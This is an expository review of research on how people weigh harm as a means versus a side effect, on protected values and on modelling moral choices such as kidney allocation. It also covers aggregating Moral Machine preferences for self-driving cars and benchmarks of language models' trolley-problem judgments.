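Feltz and May combined 101 published and unpublished studies that compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect. The studies had 24,058 participants in total, and the gap between judgments was expressed in standard deviations. In many studies, such as those using the footbridge case, the agent touched the victim only when the harm was a means, so Feltz and May analysed these separately. The table shows the results for studies that used rating scales.

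| Who judged the two kinds of case | All studies | With personal contact | Without personal contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| The same people | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Without contact, the effect is less than half as large, but probably not zero. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.02 to 0.80 for studies that gave the cases to different people and from 0.05 to 0.42 for studies that gave them to the same people. Two later studies of the loop cases found no difference. In one, 89% of people approved in both cases, and in the other 77% did. Feltz and May think studies like these were too small to detect such a small effect.

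Feltz and May consider three interpretations. First, the means distinction may have no real role in moral judgment, and the small remaining effect may be an error in how people apply their principles. Second, contact may help people notice that a victim is being used, as opening your eyes helps you see that an object is red. Third, people may object mainly to the combination of contact and harm as a means, perhaps because that combination is typical of violence. Feltz and May doubt the first, partly because the effect also appears in cases about damaged property.

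A simple weighted model could produce the same results. If harm as a means and personal contact each have their own weight, studies that vary both will find a larger gap than studies that vary only one. The difference between 0.99 and 0.41 is therefore not evidence that the two factors interact. To test for an interaction, researchers also need cases in which the agent touches the victim but the harm is a side effect. Feltz and May cite two 2009 experiments by Greene and others that suggest the two factors do interact.

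McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024) started *To beckon or not to beckon* from two cases by the philosopher Peter Railton in which nobody pushes anyone. In one, an agent waves five workers off the track, knowing that another man will see the signal and step into the trolley's path. In the other, the agent beckons to a large man so that he steps onto the track and his body stops the trolley. Railton had found that people approved of waving but not of beckoning. McHugh and colleagues identified a confound that had probably affected his results, then ran a larger study and found that both personal force and harm as a means influenced judgments.

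In Engelmann and Waldmann's experiments, the action always killed ten people as a side effect and helped between 1 and 100 others. Whether it saved those others from dying or only improved their condition accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings of how justified the action was, compared with 6% for the number helped.

To explain this, Engelmann and Waldmann asked another 250 participants how much they valued people, fish and roses in different states, such as healthy, threatened and dead. They added up the value of the changes each action caused, and the totals explained 43% of the variation in average justification between versions. They returned to such cases with a computational model in *How to weigh lives* (2022).

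A model that counts only changes in people's condition cannot distinguish a means from a side effect, but Engelmann and Waldmann point out that it could form part of a theory that does. For instance, once an action has met the other three conditions of the traditional doctrine, people could use the model to decide whether the good effect is important enough.

### The problem of closeness

The deletion test implies that someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley doesn't intend his death. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*. If we describe what an agent needs narrowly enough, almost any death counts as a side effect. If we also count as intended whatever follows closely from what she needs, we have to say how closely it must follow, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged.

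Mikhail's version partly avoids the problem by including battery. Ned needs the train to hit the man, and deliberately causing that is battery whether or not the man dies. But this makes Ned's action and the footbridge push equally intentional, although 56% of visitors accepted the first and only 11% the second. Something else must explain that difference, such as physical contact or the man on the bridge not being on the tracks.

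The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed asking whether an agent deliberately involves the victim in something because his involvement serves her purpose, rather than whether she intends harm. One can adapt the deletion test to this question by removing the whole person instead of his death. The agent would still throw the switch if the man on the side track weren't there, but without the man on the footbridge she would have nobody to push.

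Quinn's version covers the clear cases but may cover too much. The doctrine's defenders usually say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others foresees his death without intending it. Yet he deliberately uses his own body as a shield, so Quinn's version puts him in the same category as people who use a victim. Quinn did not treat such use as absolutely forbidden, but held that it needs more benefit to justify it, which allows for a threshold or a weight.

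### Is intention about permissibility or blame?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that intentions generally affect how much we should blame someone, not whether the act was permissible. Wołk (2025) sets out his argument in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*. Suppose a prime minister is considering an air raid that would destroy a munitions plant but also kill civilians, and their deaths would weaken public support for the war. It would be strange to say that the raid is permissible only if the prime minister orders it with the right intention. Similarly, if a dying patient asks for the only drug that will relieve her pain, and the drug will also kill her, whether the doctor may give it doesn't seem to depend on the doctor's aim.

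Ralph Wedgwood replied that Scanlon's criticism applies to the absolute version of the doctrine and doesn't refute the weaker version. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen varied the bomber cases so that the terror bomber acts only to minimise civilian deaths and the tactical bomber doesn't care about civilians at all. These cases separate using people as a means from having a bad attitude towards them. Anyone who still thinks that only the terror bomber acts impermissibly cannot be objecting to his attitude. Wołk concludes that Scanlon's account of permissibility and blame doesn't depend on whether his criticism of the doctrine succeeds.

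Scanlon's argument is strongest against the kind of intention that varied in the Hank experiment, a hidden wish to kill, and less convincing about Ned and Oscar. Before acting, Ned can check whether his plan would work if the man weren't there, without examining his own motives. The prime minister's raid obscures this difference because the same bombs achieve both aims.

Survey answers may still mix judgments of permissibility with opinions about the agent. In Railton's study, 79% of people said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning the large man onto the track, while 68% said their trust wouldn't change if the roommate had waved. But people can distinguish some of these judgments. In Engelmann and Waldmann's experiments, participants judged the action more justified when it helped more people, but did not hold the agent less responsible for the ten deaths.

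### Comparing two plans side by side

*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay, Cushman and Bazerman, 2017) examines how people respond when they face both kinds of case at once. In one case, a switch diverts a runaway boxcar onto a single worker and saves three people. In the other, a switch opens a trapdoor and drops a large man in front of a boxcar, which saves five. Neither switch requires touching anyone. Some participants saw only one case, while others saw both happening at the same time and could throw one switch or neither.

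| Question | Divert, seen alone | Drop, seen alone | Both seen: divert | Both seen: drop | Both seen: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What would you do?" | 76% | 41% | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| "What would you do?", second experiment | 88% | 41% | 23% | 43% | 35% |
| "What should you do?" | 73% | 38% | 19% | 46% | 36% |

No fixed ranking of diverting, dropping and doing nothing explains the results of the first experiment, whether the ranking comes from a rule or from weights. So the results can't be explained by saying that the two extra lives simply outweighed a modest weight on using the man as a means. If the groups were alike, at least 35% of people would divert but not drop. These people rank diverting above doing nothing and doing nothing above dropping, so they should divert when they see both cases. Only 18% of participants did.

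Barak-Corren and Bazerman suggest that people who see both cases look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to state, but the doctrine of double effect is not. This would also explain why so few visitors judged Ned and Oscar differently in a single session.

The researchers then asked people who had chosen neither switch what they would or should do if that option were unavailable. Of the 62 people, 37 chose to drop the man and 20 chose to divert the boxcar. Some may have picked "neither" because the choice was difficult. But the 37 answers also fit a strict priority against killing, since the two remaining options are equal in that respect and dropping the man saves more lives.

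In a third experiment, people rated how moral each action was. Those who saw only one case rated diverting 6.0 out of 10 on average and dropping 5.0, while those who compared the two rated dropping slightly higher. These reversals show that the distinction is fragile, but they don't show that people would reject it once they understood it. Researchers could test this by explaining the doctrine to participants before showing them both cases.

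### A veto, a weight or an input to either

Whether a plan uses someone as a means is best understood as an input that people could use in either a rule or a weighted sum. The influence diagram supplies this input, and the 0.8 and 0.2 in the permissibility formula are a separate assumption about how people use it. A rule that forbids an action whenever intended harm seems likely enough could replace the sum. If people differed in how certain they had to be that harm was intended, their average judgments would still change gradually as that likelihood rose.

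The data rule out an absolute veto for many people. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to use a person in this way must reject Ned's action. In the study by Hauser and colleagues, 44% of visitors rejected it, as did 23% and 11% of participants in the two later studies of the loop, so no more than these shares can hold that view. The people who rejected it may have an absolute veto, a threshold above five lives or a large weight against using a person.

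Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, offer a way to study individuals. They gave 787 people 12 stories in two sessions a week apart. Each story presented the harm as a means in one session and as a side effect in the other, and participants could skip a dilemma if they felt unable to decide. Their model extends the CNI model with separate estimates of $C$ and $N$ for the two kinds of harm. It also allows people to notice a conflict between the outcome and the norm. If they resolve it, they follow the outcome with probability

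$$\frac{C}{C+N}$$

With $C=0.2$ and $N=0.6$, that probability is 0.25. The influence of each consideration therefore depends on its strength relative to the other, whereas in the CNI model the outcome always determines the choice if it is a factor at all. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found that people felt more conflict in some conditions than in others, a difference the CNI model cannot explain.

However, no sacrifice in their stories saved more than five lives. Researchers could distinguish a veto from a threshold or a weight by giving the same person Ned's and Oscar's choices with five, five hundred and five million people on the main track. Someone with a veto on using people would accept Oscar's action to save five people but refuse Ned's however many people it would save.

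## Protected values, interviews and repeated choices

Researchers can also ask people directly whether there is anything they would never trade. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) gave that name to values that people refuse to exchange for other goods, especially money. For example, someone who says that no benefit could justify cutting down an old-growth forest is describing an absolute constraint or a strict priority rather than a large weight.

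Baron and Spranca thought that protected values come from rules about actions rather than from the value people place on outcomes. If so, people with a protected value against destroying forests would think destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They would also refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if their purchase would affect no forest.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied similar refusals of what he called *taboo trade-offs*, which exchange something sacred for something ordinary, such as auctioning body parts. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues report that when Tetlock's team proposed trading sacred values for money, participants reacted with moral outrage and tried to reaffirm their values, which is called "moral cleansing". The outrage shows that participants found the proposals offensive, but it doesn't show that they would refuse every offer.

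### When "never" gives way

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested how firm these refusals are. They read 50 students a list of 13 acts and asked whether each was unacceptable however great the benefits. Students said so 57% of the time on average, and 64% of the time for doctors removing dying patients' organs without consent. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify each act they had ruled out. They could do so about half the time, but they withdrew only 10% of their refusals.

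Some of these refusals came from having only two answers to choose from. An online experiment offered more options. In 38% of cases, people said they could not imagine any situation in which the act would be acceptable. In another 28%, they called the act unacceptable as a general rule but allowed exceptions "if we are sure enough".

In a later experiment, 63 people answered questions about protected values twice, and some had to think of counterexamples in between. Among those who did this for half the items, the share of items treated as protected values fell from 48% to 34% for that half and stayed at about 46% for the rest. People seem to look for exceptions only when asked.

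In 51 cases, participants who had said "no matter how great the benefits" tried to think of a benefit that would be great enough. They gave a written example in 33 cases, then dropped the protected value in 17 of them and kept it in 16. In 11 of those 16 cases, the benefit was more of the same good, such as saving many species by giving up a few. Perhaps these participants took "benefits" to mean money or convenience, which would explain the apparent contradiction. If so, their rule was not a side constraint in Nozick's sense, which would rule out these trades too. However, participants had already seen such trades in the experiment, which may have given them the idea.

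Baron and Leshner also tested conflicts between protected values by asking people to choose between cuts to two government programmes, both of which they had protected. Someone with an absolute constraint against each cut should call both wrong. People did this in only 7% of cases, and in 66% they called neither cut wrong. These figures probably understate how many people had absolute constraints, because the experiment used a broad definition of protected values. In 23% of cases, people said that such choices can always be avoided.

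People also expressed protected values less often when the harm was smaller or less likely. An absolute constraint that applies only above some level of risk would also produce the effect of probability, so that effect doesn't show that people were weighing trade-offs. It is harder to reconcile an absolute constraint with the effect of size, because people with protected values tend to say that the amount of harm makes no difference.

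"Never" is often an overstatement, but most refusals did not change after these challenges. Even those refusals may not be absolute, because the participants had to think of the benefits themselves. Someone who can't think of a good enough reason in a few minutes might still accept one that a researcher offered.

### Protected values and amounts

Suppose a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 other species downstream. In three experiments, Ritov and Baron (1999, *Protected values and omission bias*) found that people with protected values were especially reluctant to cause harm by acting. They call this preference for harmful omissions over harmful acts *omission bias*, though someone who follows a rule against causing extinctions would not consider it a bias.

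Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, suspected that the result depended on how the question was asked. They gave 74 students the dam problem and two similar ones. Half of the students named the largest loss they would cause to prevent a greater one. The other half answered yes or no to each of a series of losses, such as 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species.

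Among students who named a number, those with more protected values accepted smaller losses (a correlation of −0.57), but among those who answered the series of questions, students with more protected values accepted larger losses (a correlation of 0.38). Each group had only 37 students, so the second correlation is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.63.

Bartels and Medin suggest that the open question draws attention to whether people should act at all, while a series of amounts implies that some trade is appropriate. They compare this to selling a family heirloom. The owner may be reluctant to sell at any price, but if she does sell, her respect for the heirloom may make her hold out for the best price. The war dilemma may lead people to consider trade-offs in the same way.

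This is good evidence that a moral commitment doesn't always make people ignore amounts. But the score records only the largest loss a student accepted, so someone who answers yes to every question gets the highest score even if they ignore the numbers.

Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that people more often associated protected values with a duty to act than with a ban on acting. A model that treats every moral rule as a penalty on acting would misrepresent these duties. The study also found that the way options were framed affected the choices of people with few protected values, but not those of people with strong ones.

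### How people explain their choices

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Neither choice requires harming anyone, so a rule here ranks the patients' claims rather than limiting what one may do to them. The interviews still show what kinds of rules people say they use.

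Half of the participants described a threshold or some other non-linear way of treating a feature. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether it happens to one child or two. Some thought time on the waiting list mattered only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others gave a feature more or less importance depending on another, such as counting children only if they were young. A linear model cannot represent these judgments because it gives each extra child or year the same value regardless of the patient's other features.

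One participant put years of life gained first and considered dependents "only if the first factor is close". This rule can have a stranger result than the strict priority it resembles. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than five years.

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

A and B are close in age, so A gets the kidney because of the extra dependent. B gets it over C for the same reason. But A and C are eight years apart, so C gets it over A. No set of weights can produce this circle, because a patient's total can't be both higher and lower than another's. A circle that kept recurring would be stronger evidence of a rule than any number of refusals to trade. Researchers would need to repeat the questions, because someone who weighs inconsistently will sometimes produce a circle by accident.

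In the interviews, the researchers described five ways of deciding. Participants gave the highest ratings to if-then rules and to weighing features, and many chose weighing as the best match, so the interviews don't show that people prefer rules to weights. Participants could say which features mattered more, but not by how much.

Four participants changed their minds about a feature during the interview. One had said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments. Some also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Most visitors in the study by Hauser and colleagues could not explain their trolley judgments, so some of the rules interviewees described may be rationalisations. The explanations are more credible where interviewees worked through a choice aloud than where they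 described their general approach.

### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) checked whether people give the same answers on different days. Participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

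When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. For the three controversial pairs in the larger study, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Given how much participants varied, two answers by the same person to the same controversial pair would differ about one time in five. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

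Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers varied, since they took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual ones. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted weights to each person's choices and found that answers to the controversial pairs were less stable when the two patients had similar weighted totals (the correlation between stability and the gap in totals was 0.43).

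A noisy weigher would behave this way, whereas someone who followed a strict rule without mistakes would never change an answer. However, the correlation is partly circular because the repeated pairs made up a fifth of the choices used to fit the weights. A person who always gave the same answer to a pair would therefore tend to get a larger gap for it. People who switch between rules could also hesitate over hard cases and change their answers.

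The researchers then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. They did the same for a simulated decider who always followed one strict order. In the first study, this decider chose the patient with more dependents, then used alcohol, crimes and years gained to break ties. The table shows how often two models agreed when they were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. (A decision tree is a sequence of simple questions about the features.)

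| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Simulated strict order, different sessions | 88% | 89% |
| Different people, all sessions | 75% | 73% |

Models trained on different sessions of the simulated decider's choices differed on more than one prediction in ten, even though its rule never changed, because each model was trained on only 60 choices. The real participants' models differed more often by seven to nine percentage points, and this gap is the better estimate of how much people changed. The table shows people agreeing with themselves only slightly more than with others. The true difference is probably larger, because the models in the last row were trained on up to ten times as much data, which reduces random disagreement.

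Unstable answers are a problem for precise weights as well as strict rules. Pairs with nearly equal totals are the most informative about how someone trades one feature for another, and these are the pairs on which people change their minds.

### Letting people decline to choose

Some people may change their answers because they would rather not choose. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, treated this reluctance as data. They asked 122 people to make 15 choices about who should get a kidney, and let about half of them answer that they would flip a coin.

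| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | Not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People used the coin for 30% of their answers. If the two groups were alike, about 71% of those answers would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice. If people had been indifferent in those cases, the answers would have split evenly.

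In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, two patients who need a kidney differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the one who drank less, but most people who could flip a coin instead did so. A model fitted to the forced choices would show a strong preference based on one drink, although most people would rather give both patients the same chance. The Moral Machine had the same problem because it offered no option to treat people equally.

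In a second study, the researchers modelled why people decline to choose. If patients A and B have values $u_A$ and $u_B$, one model gives the three possible answers these scores:

$$S_A=u_A-u_B,\qquad S_B=u_B-u_A,\qquad S_{\text{coin}}=\lambda$$

The probability of each answer is $e$ raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all three answers. With $\lambda=1$, someone flips the coin 58% of the time when the patients have equal value and 27% of the time when their values differ by 2. In other models, people flip the coin because both patients have strong claims, both have weak claims, the patients are very different, or neither is better in every respect.

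Each participant made 40 choices, half for fitting the models and half for testing them. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the model based on similar values fitted best for 29, the one based on two strong claims for 22, a neural network for 30, and an ordinary logit model for only 5. This suggests that people decline to choose for different reasons, but it is weak evidence of any one person's reason. The similar-values model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 43%, compared with 41% for the logit model.

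Two of the models also beat the logit model among people who had to choose, but possibly for a technical reason. The researchers limited weights to between −1 and 1, and both models use the difference in value as the score for each patient, which doubles the effect of every weight. This doubling would improve the fit for consistent people whether or not they felt indecisive.

### Learning thresholds from choices

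Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to build the thresholds that people had described in interviews into a model. The model first applies an *editing rule* to each feature, which converts the feature's value into a score, and then adds up the scores:

$$P(A)=\sigma\left(\sum_i\big[h_i(a_i)-h_i(b_i)\big]\right)$$

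Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the patients' values on feature $i$, $h_i$ is the editing rule and $\sigma$ is the logit curve. In an ordinary weighted model, $h_i$ must be a straight line. In this model, each value of the feature gets its own fitted score, and the scores can't switch between rising and falling as the value increases. If the scores for zero, one and two dependents are 0, 1.5 and 1.5, the person cares whether a patient has dependents but not how many. The model can also let one feature change the editing rules for the others.

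For one real participant, going from zero dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two, and extra decades of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The model predicted 78% of this person's choices, compared with 76% for a logistic model (the ordinary weighted sum with a logit rule) and 70% for a decision tree.

The researchers also simulated five deciders with known rules. One gave a patient one point each for having dependents, spending more than six years on the waiting list and gaining more years of life than the other patient, with some random noise. The model recovered both thresholds. The table shows average accuracy on choices not used for fitting.

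| Model | 15 people, first kidney study | 40 people, second kidney study | Five simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The editing rules predicted real people's choices only slightly better than ordinary weights did. That could mean few people use thresholds, but unstable answers also limit how accurate any model can be. The features also had only a few levels, and a straight line can approximate a threshold fairly well over three values. The new model's advantage is therefore mostly that it describes how a person decides, and Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test whether users understand and trust the descriptions.

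The model is much better suited to finding a threshold within one feature than a strict priority between features. It predicted the two simulated deciders with strict priorities better than the logistic model did. But because it adds up scores, it can represent a strict priority only if its weights satisfy the condition in Kohli and Jedidi's theorem. The theory behind the model also assumes that no choice is completely certain, so it doesn't cover someone who never breaks a rule.

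It also doesn't cover circular choices, including those of the interviewee who considered dependents only when the years were close. The fifth simulated decider chose whichever patient was better on more features, a rule that can also produce circular choices. This was the only decider for whom the new model did not beat both the logistic model and a neural network.

The people who explained their rules in interviews made only three choices each, while those who made hundreds of choices did not explain them. Combining the two methods would help show which stated rules are rationalisations. If someone says in advance that it makes no difference whether there is one child or two, and the scores learned from her next 300 choices are the same for both, her rule is probably not a rationalisation.

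## Aggregated weights as a guide for machines

A self-driving car could have only one policy, even if researchers knew exactly how each person weighs lives or which rules she follows. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to combine models of individuals into a single policy, using 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine.

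### From individual voters to a single model

They treat each visitor as a voter. First they fit a set of weights to each voter's own choices, using a curve very similar to the logit choice rule. Then they average the weights:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

Here $\beta_i$ is voter $i$'s list of weights and $N$ is the number of voters. In an emergency, the car would use the averaged weights to calculate a total for each possible outcome, then choose the outcome with the highest total. The weights are averaged in advance because the car can't run a million separate models in a split second.

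Noothigattu and colleagues prove that most common voting rules would accept the same choice if the summary model describes the voters accurately. To measure how much is lost by summarizing, they compared the summary model's choices with votes among the individual models in 3,000 dilemmas. With two options, the results matched 98.2% of the time.

That is good evidence that averaging loses little, but not that the individual models are right. Each voter made only about 14 choices, but each model has 23 weights. In simulations with only ten features and 30 choices per voter, the fitted models identified the group's favourite among five options 84% of the time. With twenty features, this fell to 75%. The researchers acknowledge that 14 choices may be too few, and suggest Kim and colleagues' hierarchical approach as a remedy.

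Having fewer choices than weights also makes the size of the fitted weights arbitrary, as it is for a consistent rule-follower, because some set of weights will nearly always fit a voter's answers perfectly. Their size doesn't affect which option the model predicts the voter will prefer, but larger weights have more influence on the average.

### One person with a constraint

Suppose ten people's values determine when a car may swerve into a bystander to save others. Nine of them consider only the number of deaths, giving each death a weight of −1 and swerving a weight of 0. The tenth also gives each death −1, but she has a nearly absolute constraint against swerving into a bystander and gives it −1,000.

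| How the weights enter the average | Average penalty for swerving, in deaths | Number the car must save before it swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 102 |
| Unchanged, but the tenth person's penalty is a million | 100,000 | 100,002 |
| Everyone's list of weights scaled to the same length | 0.11 | 2 |

In the first row, nine out of ten people would swerve to save two, yet the car would let a hundred people die rather than swerve. The tenth person doesn't agree with the car either, since she would swerve only to save about a thousand or more. If her constraint were absolute, her penalty would be infinite, which would give her a veto over everyone else.

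Scaling prevents this by dividing each person's weights by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The nine people's weights stay at −1 for a death and 0 for swerving, while the tenth person's become roughly −0.001 and −1. The averages are then about −0.9 and −0.1. However strong the tenth person's constraint is, it can't make swerving count for more than a ninth of a death, so the car swerves to save two people.

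The result also depends on the units. If the researcher counts deaths in tens instead of ones before scaling, the penalty rises to 1.1 deaths and the car must save three people, although nobody's values have changed.

Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the voters' weights without scaling them to a common length. Voters who answer consistently therefore have more influence, because their fitted weights are larger. The 98.2% match suggests that extreme weights seldom led to a choice the majority opposed. But the Moral Machine's dilemmas involved only small groups, so the match could not reveal a disagreement about saving a hundred people.

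### What a minority can expect

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed the scaled version. They imagined a majority and a minority, each with a single set of weights, and dilemmas spread evenly in all directions. If we draw each set of weights as an arrow, the share of disputes that the minority wins is

$$\frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority}}{\text{angle between the minority and the majority}}$$

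The table applies this formula to a minority of 30%.

| Share of dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Share of those disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 67% | 21% |
| 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. But a majority vote on each dilemma would give it nothing, so averaging is better for the minority when everybody answers honestly.

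People who know that their answers will set policy may exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can report weights that make the average match its own true preferences. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group could gain by changing its report. No stable outcome exists if the groups are nearly equal in size and almost directly opposed. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, and they answered dilemmas instead of reporting weights. The risk is greater for systems that people know will act on their answers.

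Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. In the example of the ten people, the median penalty for swerving is zero. Another method, *random dictatorship*, picks one person at random and follows her preferences. Each group then gets its proportional share of the decisions and nobody has a reason to lie, but economists have objected that the method leaves too much to chance. It also suits constraints badly. The tenth person thinks that cars must never swerve into bystanders, but her rule would apply to only one crash in ten.

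### Weights from students and rules from a commission

*Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, a more recent attempt to derive a policy from choices, combines a strict priority with weights. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) recruited 89 people, mostly students, on a Dutch university campus and excluded two who failed checks. In each of 24 scenarios, participants chose one of two actions by an automated vehicle, or neither. The actions differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of their life the victim had already lived, legality and environmental damage.

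The resulting *goal function*, which determines which action the vehicle should prefer, has two stages. If one action would cause at most a minor injury and the other a serious injury or death, the vehicle must choose the first. Otherwise, the function adds up weights. The strict first stage came from a pilot study with ten people. The main experiment never set minor harm against severe harm, because the researchers expected severe harm to make everything else irrelevant. Its data therefore can't show whether participants had this priority.

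The weights correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy may be modest partly because a single set of weights had to represent everyone, and agreement among participants was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The weights can also have unwelcome consequences. In the first version for dangerous situations, killing someone fully responsible for the danger has a score of −0.70, while seriously injuring someone who is not responsible at all has a score of −1.45. If nothing else differed, the vehicle would kill the first person to avoid injuring the second. The strict stage doesn't prevent this, because it puts serious injury and death in the same category. Many of the estimates were strongly correlated, and Gros and colleagues later dropped several, so the individual weights are not reliable enough to guide a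 real car.

Their function also penalises harm to younger people more than harm to people near the end of life. The German ethics commission's 2017 ban on distinctions based on personal features rules this out, whatever the public prefers. The ban works like a side constraint on the software, because it excludes age before any weighing begins. The commission left open the possibility of general programming to reduce the number of injuries.

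*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) gives one reason for a commission to overrule the public. Values inferred from Moral Machine choices show what individuals prefer, whereas the designers of a moral machine would presumably want to know whether it is moral. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) compares averaging moral judgments to a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, but an ox has one true weight that anyone can check. Averaged moral judgments often reflect the majority's view, which in parts of Europe includes prejudice against Roma people.

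Defenders of aggregation reply that it can cancel out individual mistakes. This works only if the mistakes point in different directions, so averaging will not remove a prejudice that most people share.

### Scoring language models against the human average

Researchers also use the Moral Machine's averages to evaluate language models. In results from January 2026, Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations. He calculated nine AMCEs for each one and measured their distance from the human averages:

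$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

Here $m_k$ is the language model's average effect for feature $k$ and $h_k$ is the human one. Larger models tended to be closer to the human averages. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%, so halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among smaller models.

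A small distance doesn't mean that a model decides as people do. Suppose one model spares humans over pets in a random 80% of dilemmas. Another always spares the humans when there are one to four characters on each side, and the pets when there are five. If all group sizes are equally common, both models have an effect of 0.6, very close to the human 0.58, even though the second would always sacrifice five people to save five dogs.

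A large distance also doesn't mean that a model has bad values. A model that followed the German rules would always spare humans over pets and would ignore age. Its effects would be 1 for species and 0 for age, compared with human averages of 0.58 and 0.49. Those two differences would put it at a distance of at least 0.65, even if it matched people on the other seven features. Takemoto notes that the score measures agreement with one aggregate profile, drawn mostly from Western participants, and not with a universal moral standard.

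### Language models that act as if they had priorities

Other tests check for an order of priorities. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave 90 dilemmas to ten small and medium-sized language models, with and without instructions to follow a ranked list of rules. They scored the answers with weights that imitate strict priority. If scores move in steps of a tenth, three ranked rules get weights of 220, 20 and 1. One step on the top rule adds 22 to the total, more than the 21 that the two lower rules can add between them, as Kohli and Jedidi's theorem requires.

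Without instructions, nine of the ten models scored highest on a list that puts avoiding direct physical harm above minimising total harm. This is weak evidence, because Singh and colleagues warn that scores on different lists are not comparable. The answers to individual dilemmas are more informative. All ten models pulled the switch to save five people in over 90% of runs. In the footbridge dilemma, nine of them refused to push someone off in more than half of the runs, even when the instructions put minimising harm first. Under such instructions, most models also refused to let a surgeon kill one patient to save five.

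The researchers describe this as a profile of behaviour, not as evidence of a hierarchy inside the models. Safety training may have taught the models to avoid text that resembles direct harm. Their training data may also have included the usual answers to trolley problems. Because each sacrifice saves only five people, the refusals are consistent with either a strict rule or a large weight against the sacrifice.

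Leading models from the spring of 2026 behave similarly. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five of them on 100 scenarios. All five approved of pulling the switch, and all but Gemini 3 Flash rejected the footbridge push. These four mostly gave the reason that one must not use a person merely as a means. Yet two of them, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5, approved of the loop case, which in its standard form also uses a man's body to stop the trolley. Either their judgments don't follow the principle they state, or they fail to classify the loop case under it.

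The models' explanations were also less stable than their verdicts. Turning on extended reasoning changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios and the stated ethical theory in 9% to 19%.

Testing a language model for a constraint is much easier than testing a person, because researchers can give a model thousands of questions, while a person would get bored. They could vary the numbers and probabilities in the footbridge case far more widely than they can with people. They would learn how the model's answers change, but not whether those answers are a good guide for anyone else.

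### The case for averaging and the alternatives

Any policy that applies to everyone has to summarise disagreement somehow. A majority vote discards the losing side's views, and a commission may never have asked the public for theirs. Noothigattu and colleagues intend the averaged model to be a last resort, for cases where the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it. They also hope to add ethical and legal principles over time, with the public's averaged choice as a fallback. When the average is used this way, legislators can consult it without being bound by it. One who plans to forbid decisions based on age, for example, may still want to know how many people would object.

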